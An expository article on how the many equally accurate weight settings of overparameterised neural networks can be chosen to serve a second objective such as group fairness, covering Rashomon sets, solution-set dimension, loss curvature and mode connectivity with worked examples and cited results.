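# How the many equally good solutions of an overparameterised neural network can serve a second objective

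## What it means to have many equally good solutions and a second objective

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as an estimate of whether the applicant will repay. Training sets the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, so that its outputs match a collection of known examples. Many networks have more weights than the examples can determine, so very many settings of the weights match the examples equally well. A developer can choose among these settings by a second criterion, such as whether the model treats two groups of people alike. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe this as a shift from asking which model is the most accurate to asking which accurate model to choose. Whether the choice makes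 the model worse at the original task depends on how the settings differ and on the data used to test it.

### Parameters, loss and training

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write a basic network with L layers as

f(x; w) = σ_L(W_L σ_{L−1}(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ_1(W_1 x) ⋯))

Here x is the input, each W is a matrix of weights, and w stands for all the weights together. Each σ is a nonlinear function that training does not change. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

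The loss measures how badly the network does on given data. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it is often the average squared error, L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, from w to w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size.

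A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest thinking of each example as a constraint and each parameter as an unknown. With more unknowns than constraints, a perfect fit (called interpolation) is usually possible, and usually more than one setting of the parameters achieves it. Such networks often fit even noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well on new data. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) points out that the largest language models typically train on several tokens (word fragments) per parameter, whereas earlier deep networks had many parameters and limited data. We therefore can't assume that these models fit their training data perfectly, although many parameter settings may still score about equally well.

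### The solution set and the near-optimal set

The loss that must not get worse is the primary objective, L₁. The further goal is the secondary objective, L₂. All settings that reach the lowest possible primary loss make up the solution set:

S = {w : L₁(w) = min L₁}

Real training seldom reaches the exact minimum, and a developer may accept a slightly worse score in any case. The near-optimal set therefore allows a tolerance ε:

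S_ε = {w : L₁(w) ≤ min L₁ + ε}

Researchers also call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for the common case in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set by the loss on the training data and counts two settings of the weights that compute the same function as one model. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tolerance typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%.

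Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, describe the usual substitute, which is to train repeatedly from different random starting weights and discard every model that misses the required performance. A developer who picks the fairest of the remaining models may miss a fairer one that those training runs didn't produce.

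### Two fairness gaps

Fairness between groups is the secondary objective with the most developed measurements. Let A be a person's group (0 or 1), Y the true outcome (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for approval). The demographic parity gap is

|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

This is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. For a model that outputs a score, it is instead the difference between the groups' average scores. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) likewise uses averages to express demographic parity.

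The equality of opportunity gap looks only at people who deserve approval:

|Pr(Ŷ = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)|

Among people who would repay, the equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share the lender refuses. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion using the share approved, which gives a gap of the same size.

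They proposed equality of opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor if the groups repay at different rates. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a model that predicts every case correctly has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points and an equality of opportunity gap of zero. The developer's choice of gap can therefore determine in advance whether fairness and accuracy conflict.

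### An example with three weights

A model small enough to solve by hand already shows the main effect. It is linear, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and it must output 1 on each of two training inputs, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). That requires w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1. Two equations leave one of the three weights free, and every perfect fit has the form

w = (1 − t, 1 − t, t)

for some number t. Changing t moves the weights along the direction (−1, −1, 1), which gives zero when multiplied with either training input. This is a flat direction: the loss stays constant along it. Its multiples make up the null space of the training data, and a perfect fit determines a linear model only up to that null space, as *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes. The same fact appears in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues here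 are 3, 1 and 0. The zero belongs to the flat direction. In general a linear model with d weights and n < d examples has at least d − n flat directions, and a similar count holds for wide neural networks.

Suppose two new people, one from each group, have inputs (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). The model's outputs for them are 1 − t and t, so the demographic parity gap between them is |1 − 2t|.

| t | Weights | Sum of squared weights | Score, first person | Score, second person | Gap |
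|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows have a training loss of exactly zero. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at t = 2/3. At the start both outputs are 0 and both errors are −1, so the first step moves the weights to a multiple of the sum of the two inputs, (1,1,2). At any point c(1,1,2) the model outputs 3c on both examples, so the errors are equal and the next step also ends at a multiple of (1,1,2). With a step size of 0.1, c is 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219 after the first three steps and approaches 1/3, where both outputs equal 1. The resulting weights, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), have the smallest sum of squares of all perfect fits.

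The general reason is that every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent "can never move" at right angles to all of them, as *Direction Matters* (2020) explains. It therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. If training starts at (1/6, 1/6, −1/6) instead of zero, the model still outputs 0 on both training inputs, so its initial loss is the same, but it ends at t = 1/2. Nothing in the training data favours the gap of 1/3, which came from the starting point and the algorithm.

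A modest gap in scores can lead to a large gap in decisions. Suppose both new people would repay and the lender approves any score of at least 0.4. At t = 2/3 it refuses the first person and approves the second, so the equality of opportunity gap is 1. At t = 1/2 it approves both, so the gap is 0.

The fairer fit does not increase the error on the training data. Its effect on the error for the new people depends on their true outcomes, which we can't tell from the two training examples. If both outcomes are 1, the squared errors sum to 5/9 at t = 2/3 and 1/2 at t = 1/2, so the fairer fit is also more accurate. If the outcomes are 0 and 1, the sums are 2/9 and 1/2, so removing the gap more than doubles the error.

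*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a similar example. The true answer is twice the sum of three features, but the single training example contains only the first, so the smallest-norm fit gives the other two a weight of zero. The paper then adds a redundant fourth feature, a fixed combination of the first three, and the smallest-norm fit uses it. This effectively gives the second and third features weights of 2 and −2, although the true weights are both 2. Both fits match the training example perfectly, but the new one predicts better for people who vary mostly in the second feature and worse for people who vary mostly in the third.

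The rule that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights is less exact for networks with nonlinear units. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with one or two ReLU units on random inputs of very high dimension. They proved that gradient descent ends close to the smallest-norm fit, at a distance of order √(n/v), where v is the total variance of the inputs. Earlier work had shown that the rule is exact when the training inputs are at right angles to one another, and that no such rule exists in the worst case. Gradient descent therefore still selects one of many solutions in a real network, but we can't always predict which one.

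### Three kinds of freedom

Equally good settings can differ in three ways, and the type of difference determines which secondary objectives they can serve. They may differ only in their parameter values and compute the same function on every input (same-function freedom). They may agree on the training data but differ on other inputs (unseen-input freedom). Or they may differ on the training data too, while staying within the tolerance (tolerance freedom).

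**Same-function freedom** comes from a network's architecture. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the transformations of the weights that leave every output unchanged. One swaps two hidden units together with their connections. Another multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number α and divides its outgoing weights by α, so the two changes cancel. For example, suppose the network c·ReLU(ax) has one training example, which requires the output 4 at x = 1. The network fits it perfectly exactly when a > 0 and ac = 4. Infinitely many settings meet these conditions, and they all compute the same function, differing only in the size of the weights. The sum of the squared weights is 17 when a = 4 and c = 1, but 8 when a = 2 and c = 2.

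Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, conclude that any quantity which changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the weights and not of the learned function. The freedom to choose among weights that compute the same function can therefore serve only objectives that concern the weights themselves. The main practical case is sparsity, which means having many weights equal to zero so that the model needs less computation to run. *Sparsity Induction for Accurate Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models* (2026) rescales pairs of weight matrices in a language model by opposite factors before pruning, the step that sets weights to zero. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) uses rotations, replacing a weight matrix W with WR and its input X with RᵀX. Since RRᵀ is the identity, the product is still WX. Neither method's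 preparation changes the function, but the pruning that follows does, and it may reduce accuracy.

Choosing a different solution cannot make the network c·ReLU(ax) fairer. Both fairness gaps depend only on decisions, groups and outcomes, a property that Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", so two settings of the weights with identical outputs have identical gaps on any data. A large set of solutions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a fairer model exists. This network and the three-weight model both have a curve of perfect fits, but only the three-weight model's fits can differ in fairness.

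The three-weight model has **unseen-input freedom**. Zhao and colleagues describe its counterpart among transformations as data-dependent symmetry, which preserves the outputs on a given batch of data but not necessarily on other data. This freedom can serve any objective that depends on outputs away from the training data, including fairness towards new people. It can also serve sparsity, but fairness and sparsity may conflict. For example, the sparsest perfect fit in the table, (0, 0, 1), has a gap of 1. Moving to the fairer fit on purpose requires a training method that lowers the second loss while keeping the first at its minimum.

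Choosing among perfect fits cannot change a fairness gap on the training data. Every perfect fit reproduces the training labels, so its demographic parity gap there equals the gap in the labels, and its equality of opportunity gap is zero. A developer therefore has to measure the second objective on other data and check accuracy there too.

**Tolerance freedom** removes that restriction in exchange for some training error. If the two training people in the example instead belong to different groups and have the answers 1 and 0, every perfect fit has a training gap of 1. If the average squared error may rise to ε, the smallest possible gap is 1 − 2√ε, reached by moving each output √ε towards the other. A tolerance of 0.01 reduces the gap to 0.8, and a tolerance of 0.25 closes it.

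Even when no model fits the data perfectly, a second objective can sometimes be met without losing accuracy, because models can make the same number of mistakes on different people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives an example in which any two of the best linear classifiers disagree on 50 data points, and the predictions for 100 points depend on the choice of model. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large set of near-optimal models may well contain fair or sparse ones, but note that this is hard to prove in a given case.

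A larger tolerance also lowers the accuracy of a typical model in the near-optimal set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for a sufficiently small tolerance and a growing dataset, the average accuracy in the set approaches the best attainable accuracy minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a large dataset, a model drawn at random from the set will usually be almost a point less accurate than the best. A developer who wants a fairer model without losing accuracy has to search for one whose accuracy is also close to the best.

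## How large the set of perfect fits is in a wide network

The three-weight model has a single line of perfect fits. For an image classifier with a million weights or more, we can't list the solution set, but we can count its dimension, the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without leaving the set. The count only matters if the network can fit its training data perfectly. A 2016 experiment showed that ordinary image classifiers can do so even when the labels are meaningless.

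### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a horse might be labelled "ship", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The images now held no information about the labels, so a network could match the labels only by fitting each image individually.

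The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues measured without regularisation. Regularisation refers to measures that discourage a network from fitting noise, such as weight decay (a penalty on the sum of squared weights).

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
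| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Random guessing scores 10%, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. Yet they fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The Inception network also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

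*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for the classical theory. The training error fell even when the labels were random, and simple functions cannot match random labels. The theory therefore could not explain a large network's success on new images by supposing that the network effectively uses only simple functions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can produce any n outputs on n distinct inputs if it has 2n + p weights, where p is the number of values in each input. Their CIFAR10 inputs have 2,352 values. A single-output network with 122,352 weights can therefore give the correct answer on all 50,000 training images and a wrong answer on all 10,000 test images. Its training loss is zero, so no one could rule it out from the training data alone. A later section covers whether ordinary training produces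 perfect fits that differ much from one another.

### One equation for each training example

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out the dimension of the solution set. Suppose the network has d weights, one output and n training examples, with d larger than n. (Cooper's 2018 paper uses the letters d and n the other way round.) Write the error on example i as

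gᵢ(w) = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ

The squared loss is zero exactly when all n errors are zero, so a perfect fit solves n equations in the d weights. Cooper proved that if the errors are smooth functions of the weights, then after at most an arbitrarily small change to the labels, the set of perfect fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension d − n.

In ordinary space, one equation usually gives a surface and two give a curve, because each independent equation removes one dimension. Cooper's proof applies this idea to the weights by collecting the errors into one function, H(w) = (g₁(w), …, gₙ(w)). A value r of H is regular if the gradients ∇g₁, …, ∇gₙ are linearly independent at every w where H(w) = r. Near any such point, the implicit function theorem lets us choose d − n of the weights freely and solve for the other n. The points where H(w) = r therefore form a smooth surface of dimension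 d − n.

However, zero may not be a regular value of H. By Sard's theorem, the non-regular values of a smooth function have zero total volume, so some regular values lie arbitrarily close to zero. Cooper picks one, r, and adds rᵢ to each label yᵢ. The new errors are all zero exactly where H(w) = r, so the solution set for the adjusted labels has the stated dimension.

A network with two weights shows why the adjustment is necessary. Suppose its output is c·a·x and its one training example has input x = 1 and label 4. The perfect fits form the curve ac = 4, which has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the theorem predicts. If the label is 0 instead, the perfect fits are the two lines a = 0 and c = 0. These cross at the origin, where the gradient (c, a) is zero, so the set isn't smooth there. Changing the label to 0.01 gives a smooth curve again.

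If the network has k outputs, each example contributes k equations and the dimension is d − kn.

### Why wide networks have perfect fits

The theorem allows the solution set to be empty, so Cooper also had to show that perfect fits exist. Cooper adapted Zhang and colleagues' argument for ReLU to construct one, using a hidden layer with at least as many units as training examples.

The construction starts by taking the dot product of every input with one fixed vector, chosen so that each example gets a different number. It sorts the examples by these numbers and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the numbers. A unit outputs zero for every example below its threshold and a positive number for every example above it. The unit with the lowest threshold responds to all the examples, the next one to all but the lowest example, and so on. We can then set the output weights one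 at a time, since each new unit lets us fit the next example without changing the outputs for the earlier ones.

Suppose three examples have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and need the outputs 1, 0 and 1. Three ReLU units with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give

| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

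Example 1 requires an output weight of 2 for unit 1. Example 2 then requires −6 for unit 2, because 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Example 3 requires 10 for unit 3, because 5 − 9 + 5 = 1.

The same method works for any labels, so the small adjustment in the theorem cannot leave the set empty. In a deeper network, only the last hidden layer has to be this wide, because the earlier layers can pass the sorted numbers along. Cooper concludes that a network with a suitable smooth activation and at least n units in its last hidden layer generically has a non-empty solution set of dimension d − n.

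### The Hessian at a perfect fit

The dimension count also determines how the loss curves around a perfect fit. For the sum of squared errors, the Hessian is

2 Σ ∇gᵢ ∇gᵢᵀ + 2 Σ gᵢ · (Hessian of gᵢ)

At a perfect fit every gᵢ is zero, so only the left-hand sum remains. It is a sum of n matrices, each with curvature in a single direction. If the gradients are independent, the Hessian therefore has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues, as Cooper proved. In the three-weight model, n = 2 and d = 3, so two eigenvalues are positive and one is zero.

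In two earlier experiments that Cooper cites, most eigenvalues of the trained networks were near zero, some were clearly positive and a few were slightly negative. Eigenvalues can be negative because training stops before the errors reach exactly zero, so the right-hand sum still contributes.

A zero eigenvalue guarantees only that the loss is flat to second order. In the two-weight network, the zero direction at the perfect fit (2, 2) is (1, −1). Adding s times this direction gives the weights (2 + s, 2 − s), where the output is 4 − s² and the squared error is s⁴. With s = 0.1 the error is 0.0001, but with s = 1 it is 1. The solution set curves away from the straight line, so a method that moves the weights along zero directions to improve a second objective has to take small steps or keep correcting its course.

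### A count for one network

The network with three hidden layers of 512 units has 1,735,178 parameters. Its ten outputs on 50,000 training images give 500,000 equations. Cooper's formula therefore gives the solution set a dimension of

1,735,178 − 10 × 50,000 = 1,235,178

About 71% of the directions at a perfect fit would be flat to second order. Only a small share of these directions comes from rescaling ReLU units, which never changes the function and gives one direction for each of the network's 1,536 hidden units.

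Judging by this count, a second objective seems to use very little of the available freedom. Requiring two groups of new inputs to have the same average score, for example, adds one equation. If this equation has a solution and is independent of the others, it lowers the dimension by one, to 1,235,177. We cannot tell from the count whether such a solution exists, how far away it is, or how accurate the network would be on new inputs.

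The calculation also goes beyond Cooper's assumptions. ReLU isn't smooth, and the existence proof needs a last hidden layer of at least 50,000 units, while this network's has 512. We know from the experiment that the network can classify every training image correctly, but this only requires the right class to have the highest of the ten scores, which is a weaker condition than producing exact target numbers.

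The difference between fitting exact targets and classifying correctly is large on ImageNet. With 1,000 outputs for each of 1,281,167 images, an exact fit would have to satisfy about 1.28 billion equations, far more than the Inception network has parameters. Yet the network classified 99.53% of the training images correctly when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the true labels without regularisation. Correct classification requires only that the correct class score higher than the others. If a network achieves this for every training image, its weights can move at least a short distance in any direction in the d-dimensional weight space without causing an error.

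Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describes the most realistic case as one where the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of examples, n. The width is then on the order of √n, or about 224 for CIFAR10. Theory is much better developed for networks wider than n, but Cooper notes that networks used in practice are narrower.

### How one spare unit joins separate minima

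A high-dimensional set can still consist of separate pieces. The curve ac = 4 has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative, and no path of perfect fits connects them. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) showed how a little extra width can join such pieces.

When a network is just wide enough to fit its data, its perfect fit can be unique except for the order of the hidden units. With four hidden units, such a network has 4! = 24 perfect fits, one for each ordering, and each is an isolated point in weight space. Adding a fifth unit connects all 24.

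The connecting path works like swapping the contents of two cups using an empty third cup. Suppose the network has working units A and B and a spare unit whose outgoing weight is zero. Changing the spare unit's incoming weights doesn't affect the output, so we can make them equal to A's. A and the spare unit now compute the same number, so we can gradually move A's outgoing weight to the spare unit, keeping the total constant, until A's is zero. A is now the spare and can take over B's role in the same way. B is then free to take over A's original role from the third unit, which completes the swap. The output stays the same throughout.

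If a network needs two hidden units for a perfect fit and has three, the set of perfect fits consists of 12 connected flat pieces. If it needs three and has four, the set has 60 such pieces. In deeper networks, one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough to connect the set.

Every network on these paths computes the same function, so choosing among them cannot make a network fairer. Şimşek and colleagues also proved that there are no other perfect fits when the training data cover every possible input and the activation function meets a technical condition. Perfect fits can therefore behave differently on new inputs only because the training data leave gaps.

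Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied the case in between, where the data are finite but a network of the same kind generated the labels. Their example network has six weights. It adds two exponential units, each with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and a single unit of this type generated the labels. The network can compute the correct function in two ways. Both units can have the true unit's incoming weights, with outgoing weights that sum to the true one, which leaves one free dimension. Or one unit can match the true unit exactly while the other has an outgoing weight of zero and arbitrary incoming weights, which leaves two free dimensions.

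With three training examples, Cooper's formula gives a three-dimensional set of perfect fits. The correct solutions form one- and two-dimensional families, so they are only a thin part of that set. With six or more examples, Luo and colleagues expect only the correct solutions to remain. Cooper's formula would then give at most isolated points, but the families are still there. The formula fails because the labels are not generic, as they come from a function that the network can represent. More data can therefore remove all the freedom that matters for fairness while leaving many flat directions.

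Extra width also makes perfect fits easier to find. Şimşek and colleagues generated labels with a network of four hidden units and trained other networks on them from 50 random starting points. Networks with five units reached a perfect fit in only a fraction of the runs, while networks with 45 units consistently did. They attribute the failures to saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Their formulas show that families of saddles greatly outnumber families of perfect fits when the network has few spare units, and that the reverse holds when it has many.

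### Why gradient descent reaches a curved set

The simplest guarantees for gradient descent assume that the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, showed that the loss of an overparameterised network is generally not convex, even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a perfect fit.

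The set of perfect fits in a nonlinear network is usually curved, so the loss is usually not convex even near a perfect fit. If it were, every point on the line between two nearby perfect fits would also be a perfect fit. In the two-weight network, (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both perfect fits, but their midpoint (2.5, 2.5) gives an output of 6.25 instead of 4. The midpoint of two closer fits on the same branch also misses the curve, but by less. In networks with fewer parameters than equations, the loss is typically convex near a minimum, because the minima are isolated points at the bottom of bowl-shaped regions.

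Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a condition they call PL*, a variant of one named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz. It holds in a region if there is a positive number μ such that, everywhere in the region,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ L(w)

The gradient can then be small only where the loss is small, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a high loss. *Fit without fear* (2021) points out that such a condition, unlike convexity, allows a curved set of minimisers.

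For the two-weight network, L = (ac − 4)² and ‖∇L‖² = 4(a² + c²)L. The condition therefore holds in any region that stays away from the origin. At the origin, the gradient is zero and the loss is 16, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. From (1, 1) with a step size of 0.05, the loss starts at 9 and is 5.34, 2.07, 0.42 and 0.04 after the next four steps.

In a larger network, the condition depends on the tangent kernel, the n × n matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue gives a suitable μ. This eigenvalue is positive exactly when the n gradients are linearly independent, which Cooper's proof also requires. Counting equations suggests that the points where the gradients are dependent form a set of dimension only n − 1. In the two-weight network, where n = 1, this set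 is just the origin.

Liu and colleagues proved that if PL* holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains a perfect fit, and gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one. The loss shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. They also proved that a sufficiently wide network satisfies this condition around a random starting point with high probability, so almost any random start has a perfect fit nearby. During training, the weights of such a network move a moderate distance as a whole, but each individual weight changes very little.

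The tangent kernel does not depend on the labels, so the theorem covers random labels as well as true ones, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues observed. For the same reason, we cannot use the theorem to predict whether the perfect fit that gradient descent reaches will be accurate or fair on new data.

The theorem requires networks far wider than those used in practice. The required width grows in proportion to the number of examples and to a high power of 1/μ. With three hidden layers that power is 20, so halving μ raises the required width by a factor of about a million. The proof also assumes smooth activations, although the authors expect the same result for ReLU. Ordinary networks reach very low training loss at much smaller widths, so the theorem explains how convergence is possible but does not predict when it will happen.

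### How many random directions are enough

Dimension is a local measure and doesn't show how easy a set is to reach. Earlier experiments studied this by training networks along only a few randomly chosen directions and finding how many they needed to perform well. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining the intrinsic dimension of a solution set as the smallest number m such that a random m-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one.

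For a linear model, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of independent equations. In the three-weight model, a random line misses the line of perfect fits but a random plane crosses it, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. A larger solution set can only lower the intrinsic dimension, so a low value indicates an easy task.

Curved sets can behave differently. The curve ac = 4 comes from one equation, yet many lines in the plane miss it, including a + c = 1 and every line close to it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2, the maximum for two weights. Araya and colleagues proved that any bounded set has the maximum intrinsic dimension, because a random plane can always miss it by some distance. They suggest looser definitions that allow a small chance of missing the set or count a near miss as a hit. The earlier experiments similarly accepted any training accuracy above a threshold.

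Tight bounds have been derived for networks with one hidden layer when another network of the same kind supplies the labels and the data are unlimited. For deep ReLU networks in the same setting, there is only an upper bound, because a lower bound would require an explicit description of all the perfect fits, which nobody has yet.

### Where the dimension count stops applying

The count d − kn applies to the exact minimisers of a squared loss in a smooth network with more parameters than equations. Practical training differs from this setting in several ways.

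ReLU has a corner at zero, so Sard's theorem doesn't apply directly. Cooper's existence proof can use a smoothed version, which is zero for negative inputs and x·exp(−1/x) for positive ones. With ordinary ReLU, the solution set can be larger than the formula predicts, because if a unit outputs zero on every training example, its weights can vary without affecting the fit. For example, the network c·ReLU(ax) with the label 0 at x = 1 fits perfectly for any a ≤ 0 and any c, so its solution set contains half of the (a, c) plane, while the formula predicts a curve. Changing the label to 0.01 would remove the extra dimension, but zero is a very common label in real data, such as for borrowers who did not repay.

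Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss never reaches zero, because no finite weights give a probability of exactly one. With two classes, the loss is about 0.0067 when the correct class's score is 5 higher than the other's, and about 0.000045 when it is 10 higher. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its output layer keeps lowering the loss. The solution set defined earlier is therefore empty, and we have to work with the near-optimal set instead.

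For any positive tolerance, the near-optimal set has the full dimension d, so dimension doesn't distinguish one problem from another. A more useful measure is how far the weights can move in each direction. Near an exact minimum, a step of size s along a direction with Hessian eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λs²/2, so a tolerance of ε allows a step of about √(2ε/λ). In the three-weight model, a tolerance of 0.01 allows steps of 0.08 and 0.14 in the two curved directions and unlimited movement in the flat one. In a large network, directions with small positive eigenvalues may be almost as useful for a second objective as exactly flat ones.

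Weight decay shrinks the set differently, because it is itself a second objective. Adding the penalty γ(a² + c²) to the loss of the two-weight network, with γ between 0 and 4, leaves two minimisers instead of a curve. At both, a and c are equal and the output is 4 − γ, so the network no longer fits the example exactly. In the three-weight model, a very small penalty selects the fit with t close to 2/3, which has a gap of about 1/3. A developer who wants the fairer fit has to weaken the penalty or accept a higher penalised loss. In larger networks, weight decay does not always prevent a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues found that Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay, but AlexNet did not.

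The count is least useful for large language models, because each token the model is trained to predict adds at least one constraint. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would have at least 20 constraints for each parameter. Liu and colleagues note that very large models may look overparameterised during most of their training even though no perfect fit exists. They propose a version of the PL* condition that has to hold only while the loss is above a chosen level, and prove that gradient descent still reaches that level quickly.

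For such a model, the only exactly flat directions we can count on are those that leave the whole function unchanged, such as rescaling pairs of weight matrices. To improve a second objective that depends on the model's outputs, the developer has to search the near-optimal set, and the possible improvement depends on how much extra loss they accept. If the developer later fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples, the parameters far outnumber those examples, and a large set of settings may fit them perfectly. But many of these settings could make the model worse at what it learned before.

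## Trained networks joined by paths of nearly constant loss

The dimension count in the last section applies only to small steps away from one perfect fit. A second objective may require a much larger move, to a network that behaves quite differently. Moving that far without losing the fit along the way requires a low-loss path between the two networks. In 2018 two research groups found such paths between separately trained image classifiers. Researchers call this property mode connectivity, where a mode is a solution found by training.

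### Finding a low-loss curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. If two such networks have weights w₁ and w₂, the network at the midpoint of the straight line between them, (w₁ + w₂)/2, is usually useless. For VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the midpoint network's test error on CIFAR10 reaches 90%, the same as random guessing.

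They therefore looked for a curved route. One type they tried is a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

As t runs from 0 to 1, φ(t) moves from the first network to the second. The point θ is a third full set of weights, which pulls the curve to one side. The other type is a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ. For both types, the method keeps the two ends fixed and adjusts θ to minimise the average loss along the way:

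ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network φ(t) on a batch of examples, and moves θ down the gradient. For the Bezier curve this gradient is 2t(1 − t) times the ordinary gradient at φ(t), so a step takes only moderately more computation than in normal training.

In the two-weight network from the last section, where the output ac must equal 4, the midpoint of (1, 4) and (4, 1) has a squared error of about 5.1. The Bezier curve with θ = (1.5, 1.5) passes through the perfect fit (2, 2). Its output stays between about 3.94 and 4 along the curve, so the squared error never exceeds 0.004.

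The table gives the highest test error, in per cent, that Garipov and colleagues measured on each path. CIFAR100 is a harder version of CIFAR10, with 100 classes.

| Network | Data | Worse end | Straight line | Bezier curve | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR10 | 7.01 | 90 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR10 | 5.74 | 80.00 | 6.24 | 7.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR10 | 4.56 | 66.6 | 4.83 | 10.38 |
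| VGG-16 | CIFAR100 | 29.94 | 99.01 | 31.23 | 30.92 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR100 | 24.4 | 98.83 | 26.1 | 26.12 |

The Bezier curves add at most 1.7 percentage points to the test error, but on the two-segment path for the Wide ResNet, the test error more than doubles at the worst point, even though the training error is zero along the entire path. A path that is flat on the training data can therefore still pass through networks that do worse on new data.

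The curves are also not unique. Two runs of the method on the same pair of VGG-16 networks produced curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart, while the networks were 50 units apart.

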